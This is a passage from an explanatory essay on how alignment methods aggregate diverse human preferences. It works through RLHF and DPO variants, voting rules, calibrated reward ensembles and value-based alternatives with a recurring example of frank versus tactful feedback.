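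In the original example, the groups are 2.8 and 4.2 from the average, so the condition fails and the sign estimator picks A. Economists often assume symmetry, but this assumption rules out cases like the Pell Grant, in which a few people care a great deal and the rest hardly care.

The estimator still did well when the condition didn't hold exactly. Aouad and colleagues used 200 "digital twins", language models that imitate real people's answers to about 500 survey questions, and asked for their preferences between thousands of pairs of chatbot answers. Standard training produced rankings that differed from the twins' average utility on about 12% of the pairs, compared with 8% for the sign estimator. When preferences are represented as directions in space, the angle between the learned preference and the true average was 63° with standard training and 41° with the sign estimator. However,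 the researchers inferred the "true" utilities from how reliably each twin chose, so the test couldn't show whether reliability is a good measure of strength of preference.

In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) replace the shared *β* in DPO with a distribution of values, which they learn during training. The chance of choosing A becomes the average of the Bradley-Terry formula over this distribution. They trained two small language models on three sets of human preferences, and reported that overall performance improved by 11.2 points for one of the models, Pythia-2.8B. On PRISM, a dataset with more than 1,500 raters from varied backgrounds, the method also fitted the preferences of different demographic groups better on average, without doing noticeably worse overall.

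Letting *β* vary is more realistic, but MixDPO learns one range for the whole population and doesn't identify which raters have which value. Varying *β* also can't help Paul's side, because every *β* is positive, so the formula can make A the more likely choice only if A has the higher score. Imai and colleagues call *β* "preference strength", but a high *β* could equally mean that a rater chooses carefully.

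### Copying a random rater

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, consider a chatbot that chooses between answers with the probabilities its scores imply, rather than always giving the highest-scoring one. They assume that everyone's utility is a weighted sum of the same features, with only the weights differing between people, and that users ask the same mix of questions as the raters saw. Under these assumptions, they prove that standard training affects each person's expected welfare exactly as if the model answered each question by picking a rater at random and copying that rater's choice.

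For the career advice, such a model would recommend A 53% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure a person's welfare relative to a coin toss, as *d* × (*p* − 1/2), where *p* is now the model's chance of giving A. The average welfare is −0.8 × 0.031, or about −0.025. Always giving B would score 0.4. The model therefore does slightly worse than a coin toss, though much better than always giving A.

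Whether raters have a reason to lie also depends on how the system uses their choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues warned that people can gain by misreporting their preferences under the Borda count. Wojtowicz and colleagues find that nobody can gain by misreporting if raters choose without errors. Both can be right, because the warning is about a system that searches for the highest score. If the model instead copies a random rater, lying only makes it copy a choice the liar doesn't want.

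An AI system that copies randomly chosen raters can still lose almost all the available welfare when a small group cares intensely and everyone else mildly disagrees. Wojtowicz and colleagues looked for this pattern in people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, and didn't find it. A closely related method, which follows a randomly chosen person's preferences without their errors, lost only a limited share of the best possible total welfare. But some of the 2,387 people who had judged chatbot answers did worse under standard training than they would have under a coin toss, and some did worse than under a coin toss even when the model maximised average utility.

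They therefore suggest maximising total welfare while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, such as what they would get from a coin toss. We can check that guarantee without comparing utilities between people, since multiplying Rob's utilities by ten can't turn a gain into a loss. If there is only one question, the model has to toss a coin, because any move towards A harms Paul and any move towards B harms Rob. If there are many, Rob and Paul can each give way on the questions they care less about. But usually more than one policy meets the guarantee, and to find the one with the highest total, we need everyone's utilities on a common scale. Wojtowicz and colleagues, like Aouad and colleagues, defend adding up utilities by citing Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, which doesn't supply that scale.

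### What more data would fix

Nash learning, the sign estimator and MixDPO all prefer A in the career example, and anonymous choices give them little basis for choosing differently. Raters would also choose A 53% of the time if every rater preferred it by 0.125, and in that case A really would be the better answer. Anonymous choices can't distinguish the two cases. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that nobody can learn the ranking by average utility from anonymous choices. This obstacle would remain even if we knew that everyone had the same *β*, but better data can remove it.

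Even two choices from the same rater help. Developers can use them to estimate how much people's preferences vary, and then partly correct the scores. Shirali and colleagues also show how to find the best average exactly, if one person of each type judges every pair. Imagine panels of five, with three people like Rob and two like Paul, and keep only the unanimous verdicts. By the Bradley-Terry formula, each person's odds of choosing A over B are *e*^*d*, so the odds of a unanimous A over a unanimous B are

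*e*^(2 + 2 + 2 − 5 − 5) = *e*^(−4),

or about 1 to 55. Almost all the unanimous panels choose B, and dividing −4 by five gives the true average of −0.8.

Fewer than one panel in 500 would be unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of people, any method that trains the chatbot directly on such data and reliably finds the best average must discard every disagreement. In a test with three simulated types of rater, the researchers' method raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%.

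Asking the same person repeatedly is less wasteful. If Rob chooses A 88 times out of 100, the formula implies that he prefers it by about 2 units. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, show that a few repeats are enough. Each time we halve the gap in average utility we want to detect, we need only a fixed number of extra repeats per person, although we also need more people. But real datasets rarely have even a few repeats per person. An early dataset from LM Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, or fewer than three each on average. People may also remember what they said last time, in which case we learn nothing new by asking again.

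Aiyer and Shao's method also requires everyone to have the same known *β*. Without that assumption, more pairwise choices from Paul would give a more precise estimate of his *β* × *d*, but no number of them could separate *β* from *d*.

Developers could ask annotators to score each answer separately instead of choosing between answers. But annotators use scales differently, as people do in surveys of life satisfaction. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators' average scores on a scale from 1 to 5 ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One annotator gave a 1 or a 5 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time.

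Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 judgements of how much raters would pay to replace one answer with a better one. These amounts can distinguish a spelling mistake from dangerous medical advice. To make raters comparable, they divided each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation, which is the equal-variance rule again. They can defend this because they are using the raters to measure a single set of preferences, the developer's. If the aim is to satisfy the raters' own preferences, dividing by the standard deviation assumes that everyone cares equally about the answers overall. Using the original amounts would give more weight to raters with more money.

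We could estimate each rater's *β* if we had a pair of answers that mattered equally to everyone, since any difference in how reliably people chose between them would then be a difference in *β*. The pair would be like Adler's high and low landmarks, and somebody would have to judge that the stakes were equal. We would learn little about anyone's *β* from a choice between a safe and a lethal dose of a common medicine, even if the stakes were equal, because nearly everyone would choose the safe dose every time. The choice would have to be hard enough for people to waver, and people with different values often have different amounts at stake in such choices.

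## Can an AI system respect different values without comparing welfare?

Some AI researchers hope to deal with disagreement without working out whose preferences are stronger. Suppose people often show an assistant a story or business plan they have written and ask whether it is any good. If the work is weak, the assistant can be frank and say so plainly, or it can be tactful, praising what works and only hinting at the rest. Rob thinks that softening a verdict treats people like children, while Paul thinks that nobody should be crushed over a first attempt. They agree about how each kind of answer affects people but differ in their values, and the developer has to choose a default.

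### A separate assistant for each user

The easiest solution is for the AI system to be frank with Rob and tactful with Paul. The developer then only needs to know which answer each man prefers. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) compares this to people who disagree about where to have dinner and go to different restaurants.

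Training a separate model for each person would take far more data than one person provides. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that developers can instead describe each user by the weights that user gives to a few common features of a good answer, and estimate these weights from a handful of the user's choices. Rob's choices might show that he weights directness heavily. The developer can learn this without knowing whether directness matters more to Rob than gentleness does to Paul.

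Personalisation stops working when one person's answer affects somebody else. Suppose Rob asks the assistant to write frank comments on Paul's story, which Rob then sends to Paul. The assistant could know what each of them wants and still not know whose wishes should prevail. Conitzer and colleagues also mention a government that needs one system for all its citizens, and the risk of conflict when AI systems with different goals interact. An assistant also needs a default for new users, at least until they have said what they want.

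Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can also reinforce what people already believe. Paul wanted tact, but if his assistant never tells him plainly that a story is bad, he may go on thinking it is good, and he may not have wanted to be misled.

### Several reward models instead of one

Some of the same researchers have tried to represent disagreement without identifying who holds which view. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train several reward models and give each a weight. For any two answers, let *p* be the share of raters who prefer the first, and let *q* be the total weight of the reward models that score it higher. The set of models is *pairwise calibrated* if *q* = *p* for every pair of answers, and its error is the average of

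(*q* − *p*)².

If 60% of raters prefer the frank answer, a single model that always favours it has a squared error of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. A model that favours frankness, weighted 0.6, and one that favours tact, weighted 0.4, have a combined error of zero.

The number of models needed to bring the error below *ε* grows at most in proportion to 1/*ε*, regardless of the number of raters. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general (unless P = NP), so the researchers approximate one by training a model, training the next to correct the remaining error, adjusting the weights and repeating. On four datasets with several ratings for each pair, two to four models matched the raters' splits better than any single model that always votes the same way for a given pair could. The improvement levelled off at about six models.

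That benchmark is rather easy to beat, because an ordinary reward model also gives probabilities and could predict a 60–40 split between two answers from a small difference in their scores. The advantage of having several models is that each represents a consistent point of view, so the developer can use each one to train a separate chatbot.

The developer could then show users several chatbots' answers, merge the answers into one, or let users choose a chatbot, which is personalisation again. Another option is to pick a chatbot at random according to the weights. People like Rob would get the answer they want 60% of the time and people like Paul 40% of the time, so the average across everybody would be

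(0.6 × 0.6) + (0.4 × 0.4) = 52%.

An AI system that is always frank would satisfy 60% of people. Picking at random is arguably fairer, because the minority sometimes gets its way. But like copying a random rater, it avoids comparing people's welfare only because it doesn't account for how much they care.

The points of view also needn't belong to any real person. Suppose 60% of raters want frankness about their stories and 60% want it about their health. The same 60% could want both, or the overlap could be as small as 20% of raters. A set of models can match the two splits perfectly in either case. The researchers accept that nobody can recover from this data how raters actually combine these views, and they aim only to match the splits.

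They keep the number of models small, partly to avoid creating echo chambers. They also prove that a developer can remove models that disagree sharply with most raters without losing much accuracy. Removing them protects users from some extreme views, but it could also exclude a model that merely favours tact where nearly everyone wants frankness.

### Letting a voting rule decide

If everyone has to share one default, they could vote on it. In 2024, Conitzer and colleagues urged developers to choose a voting rule deliberately. In one of their proposals, a jury ranks several answers, an explicit rule combines the rankings, and the developer trains the reward model on the result.

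The rule used to combine voters' rankings can matter a lot. In one example, 23 voters rank three options. Suppose the options are a frank answer, a tactful answer, and a mixed answer that gives a plain verdict in gentle words.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Frank | Tactful | Mixed |
| 4 | Frank | Mixed | Tactful |
| 9 | Tactful | Mixed | Frank |
| 4 | Mixed | Frank | Tactful |
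| 2 | Mixed | Tactful | Frank |

The mixed answer wins under the Borda count, which standard training resembles. The frank answer wins under instant runoff, which eliminates the mixed answer for having the fewest first-place votes and then recounts. The tactful answer wins under ranked pairs. Majorities prefer frank to tactful (12 to 11), tactful to mixed (13 to 10), and mixed to frank (15 to 8), and ranked pairs breaks this cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority. None of these rules compares anyone's welfare, but we have to choose a rule before we can choose a default.

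Social choice theorists compare rules by the axioms, or general conditions, that each rule satisfies. One axiom is that adding a near-copy of an option, called a *clone*, shouldn't change which of the other options wins. Conitzer and colleagues thought this axiom especially relevant to chatbots, which can easily produce many versions of the same answer, and noted that the Borda count badly violates it.

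A choice of carpet was enough to break the tie over the warehouse, and a clone can also reverse a clear result. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the frank answer to the tactful one, 50% prefer the frank answer to an evasive one, and 65% prefer the tactful answer to the evasive one. The frank answer wins 55% of its comparisons on average and the tactful answer wins 52.5%, so the frank answer gets the higher score. If we add a paraphrase of the evasive answer, the averages become

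frank: (60 + 50 + 50)/3 = 53.3%,

tactful: (40 + 65 + 65)/3 = 56.7%,

and the tactful answer is now ahead. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) offers a remedy, which gives less weight to answers that have many close neighbours. If the two evasive answers share the weight of one, the frank answer is ahead again. The developer does have to decide how to measure the similarity between answers.

In 2024, Luise Ge and colleagues identified a more basic problem, which is that training can make a reward model score one answer below another even if every rater prefers the first. Their proof covers models that score each answer by a weighted sum of its features. Such a model uses the same weights for all answers, so getting this pair right may make it fit many other comparisons worse. According to Halpern and colleagues' survey, later work extended the result to more complex reward models. A method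 that can overrule every rater is hard to defend as a way of respecting their preferences, even though raters will rarely be unanimous in practice.

More recent work has turned to *maximal lotteries*, the random mixtures of answers that Nash learning aims for. A maximal lottery wins at least half its comparisons with any rival. For the 23 voters, it gives the tactful answer with probability 7/11, the frank answer with probability 3/11 and the mixed answer with probability 1/11. Adding exact copies of an answer doesn't affect the result, though adding near-copies can. But with only two options, the lottery follows the majority, as Nash learning did with the career advice.

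These axioms are good tests of whether a procedure treats voters sensibly, but they don't protect Paul if he is in the minority and has much more at stake. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* also proves that, for any algorithm of the kind it studies, there is some population for which the algorithm's result is arbitrarily far from the average reward.

### Helping the people who do worst

A developer who worries about people like Paul might try to help whoever is worst off, or choose the answer with the highest *product* of utilities, which favours more equal outcomes. In an example from Halpern and colleagues' survey, one answer gives everyone a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the rest 1. The first can stand for the mixed answer and the second for the frank one, with Rob in the half that gets 3. We can then rewrite Paul's utilities, without changing his preferences, and see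 what happens.

| Paul's utilities | Default | Rob | Paul | Sum | Lower score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Frank | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Original | Mixed | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Ten added | Frank | 3 | 11 | 14 | 3 | 33 |
| Ten added | Mixed | 2 | 12 | 14 | 2 | 24 |
| Multiplied by ten | Frank | 3 | 10 | 13 | 3 | 30 |
| Multiplied by ten | Mixed | 2 | 20 | 22 | 2 | 40 |

With the original numbers, the sum is a tie, and both the worst-off rule and the product rule select the mixed answer. Adding ten to Paul's utilities makes both rules select the frank answer. Multiplying his utilities by ten changes the result of the worst-off rule but not the product rule. The worst-off rule needs level comparisons, as it did for the warehouse. The product rule needs a zero point for each person but not a common unit.

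Ordinary reward models don't supply either. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so adding ten to all the scores in Paul's model wouldn't change any of its predictions. Suppose a developer trains one reward model for each group and tries to raise the lowest group's score. Which group is lowest depends on where the developer has set each model's zero. Setting each group's worst answer at 0 and best at 1 would settle this, but only by adopting the zero-one rule.

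For the product rule, a natural zero is what each person would have without the assistant. This turns the rule into a model of bargaining, in which people share the gains from cooperating, and we can find each person's zero without comparing their welfare. But the rule can then favour someone because he needs the assistant less. Suppose Rob has a blunt friend whose advice is worth 1.5 to him, while Paul has nobody to ask, so his zero is unchanged. The frank answer now gives Rob a gain of 1.5 and Paul a gain of 1, with a product of 1.5. The mixed answer gives them gains of 0.5 and 2, with a product of 1. The assistant should therefore give the frank answer, which Rob prefers. Bargaining may work this way, but it is a strange way to look after the people the default serves badly.

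Cai and colleagues note that the results of such methods depend strongly on the welfare function the developer chooses. These methods, like adding up utilities, also need more informative data than one choice from each rater. Halpern and colleagues' survey describes ways to get it, such as asking raters for the best of three answers or recording how long they take to decide. But Paul may take longer than Rob because he reads more slowly, so we would need another assumption to compare the strength of their preferences.

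### Letting people say they can't choose

All these methods assume that raters have preferences to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that raters' answers reflect stable preferences to varying degrees, and that researchers should find out how much they do before asking how to combine the answers. Makena, for instance, cares about both honesty and kindness, and may have no settled view about which matters more when someone shows her a bad story. In that case, the two answers are *incomparable* for her, rather than equally good. If she found them equally good, slightly better wording in the frank answer would make her prefer it, but it may not.

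Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that making people choose between incomparable options distorts what an AI system learns. Suppose that Makena rates the frank answer 3 units better for honesty and 2 units worse for kindness. If she has to choose, she gives honesty some weight *w* and kindness the remaining 1 − *w*, but *w* varies from one occasion to the next. She chooses the frank answer when

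3*w* > 2(1 − *w*),

which means when *w* is above 0.4. If *w* follows a bell curve with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, she chooses the frank answer about 84% of the time.

Suppose that correcting a mistake would make an answer 0.5 units better for both honesty and kindness. At her average weights, this is as large an improvement as going from tactful to frank. But the two values don't conflict here, so she chooses the corrected answer every time. A standard reward model would rate the correction as a far larger improvement, and would treat her wavering about frankness as error. Benavoli and colleagues, who call the current procedure "flawed from the start", prove that the system will model a perfectly rational person who chooses in this way as only partly rational.

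Their remedy is to let raters say that two options are incomparable. The system then keeps a separate utility for each value, and may treat one option as better only if it is at least as good for every value and better for at least one. Otherwise it can leave the decision to the person it is helping. This seems right for Makena, since an assistant that isn't sure how frank she wants it to be can ask her. It doesn't help with Paul and Rob, who both know exactly what they want. The rule becomes the Pareto principle when each man has one utility, and it ranks neither answer above the other, so the developer would still have no default despite having more accurate data.

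### Asking for reasons

A rater who picks the frank answer may believe, like Rob, that honesty is a form of respect, or may just be in a hurry and would be equally happy with a short tactful answer. The choice looks the same in the data either way. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) use this kind of point against what they call the *preferentist* approach, which treats preferences as an adequate representation of people's values and tries to satisfy them. They think people construct their preferences from reasons. In their model, a person evaluates the options by several different values, weighs these values against one another where possible, and then decides.

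Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also observe that raters usually judge whether an answer is good of its kind, for example whether it is helpful or harmless, rather than what would be best for themselves. They therefore propose that developers train each AI system to meet standards suited to its role, and that the people affected negotiate those standards. A writing tutor for children could then be gentler than an editor for professional novelists.

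Without comparing anyone's welfare, Paul and Rob could probably agree that a good assistant never calls weak work strong and never humiliates anyone. This standard excludes flattery and abuse, and perhaps some tactful answers that hint too faintly at a work's weaknesses. But a careful, tactful answer and a frank, civil one would both meet it, so they would still have to agree on a default.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea into *thick models of value*. These models would record why people want things, how their values support one another, and which values they share. They would separate lasting values from passing tastes, social pressure and addiction, and apply the lasting values to new situations. A preference ranking can show that one group puts free speech above content moderation and another does the opposite, but it leaves out the arguments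 the groups could use to persuade each other. Edelman and colleagues also think written instructions such as "be honest and kind" are not enough, because the words alone don't specify what these values are or how they fit together.

Edelman and colleagues argue that even researchers who study only preferences rely on a theory of value. To find out whether someone values integrity, a researcher might ask them to choose between telling the truth and being kind, but the researcher must already understand integrity to know that this is a good question. This is a fair point about how to collect preferences, and it also makes thick models more controversial. Rob may think Paul's wish for tact is just touchiness, and Paul may think Rob just enjoys sounding tough. Whoever builds the model has to decide which of these attitudes are values, much as a theorist who launders preferences has to decide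 which ones to remove. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples.

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on making AI systems follow human values and found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences instead. They drew the sample from papers that cite four influential works, mostly about learning from human feedback, which may exaggerate how common this is. Their complaint is still reasonable, since a developer who claims to have given an assistant human values should be able to say what those values are.

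Understanding people's reasons better could also reduce the disagreement. If Rob learned that Paul wants the truth too and objects only to hearing it in the first sentence, they might both accept the mixed answer. But some people will want an immediate verdict however well they understand Paul, and someone has to weigh their reasons against his. Conitzer and colleagues discuss letting principles vote in place of people. Honesty would presumably favor the frank answer and kindness the tactful one, so we would have to decide how much weight to give each.

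Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could reply that a group can weigh values without comparing welfare. The group could decide that an assistant should put honesty first because of its job, without claiming that Rob gains more from frankness than Paul loses. This is a coherent way to choose a default, and Paul might accept it as fair even though he argued against it. But people who disagree about frankness will often give reasons such as "it hurts beginners more than it helps anyone else". To judge that claim, the group would have to compare what beginners lose with what other people gain.
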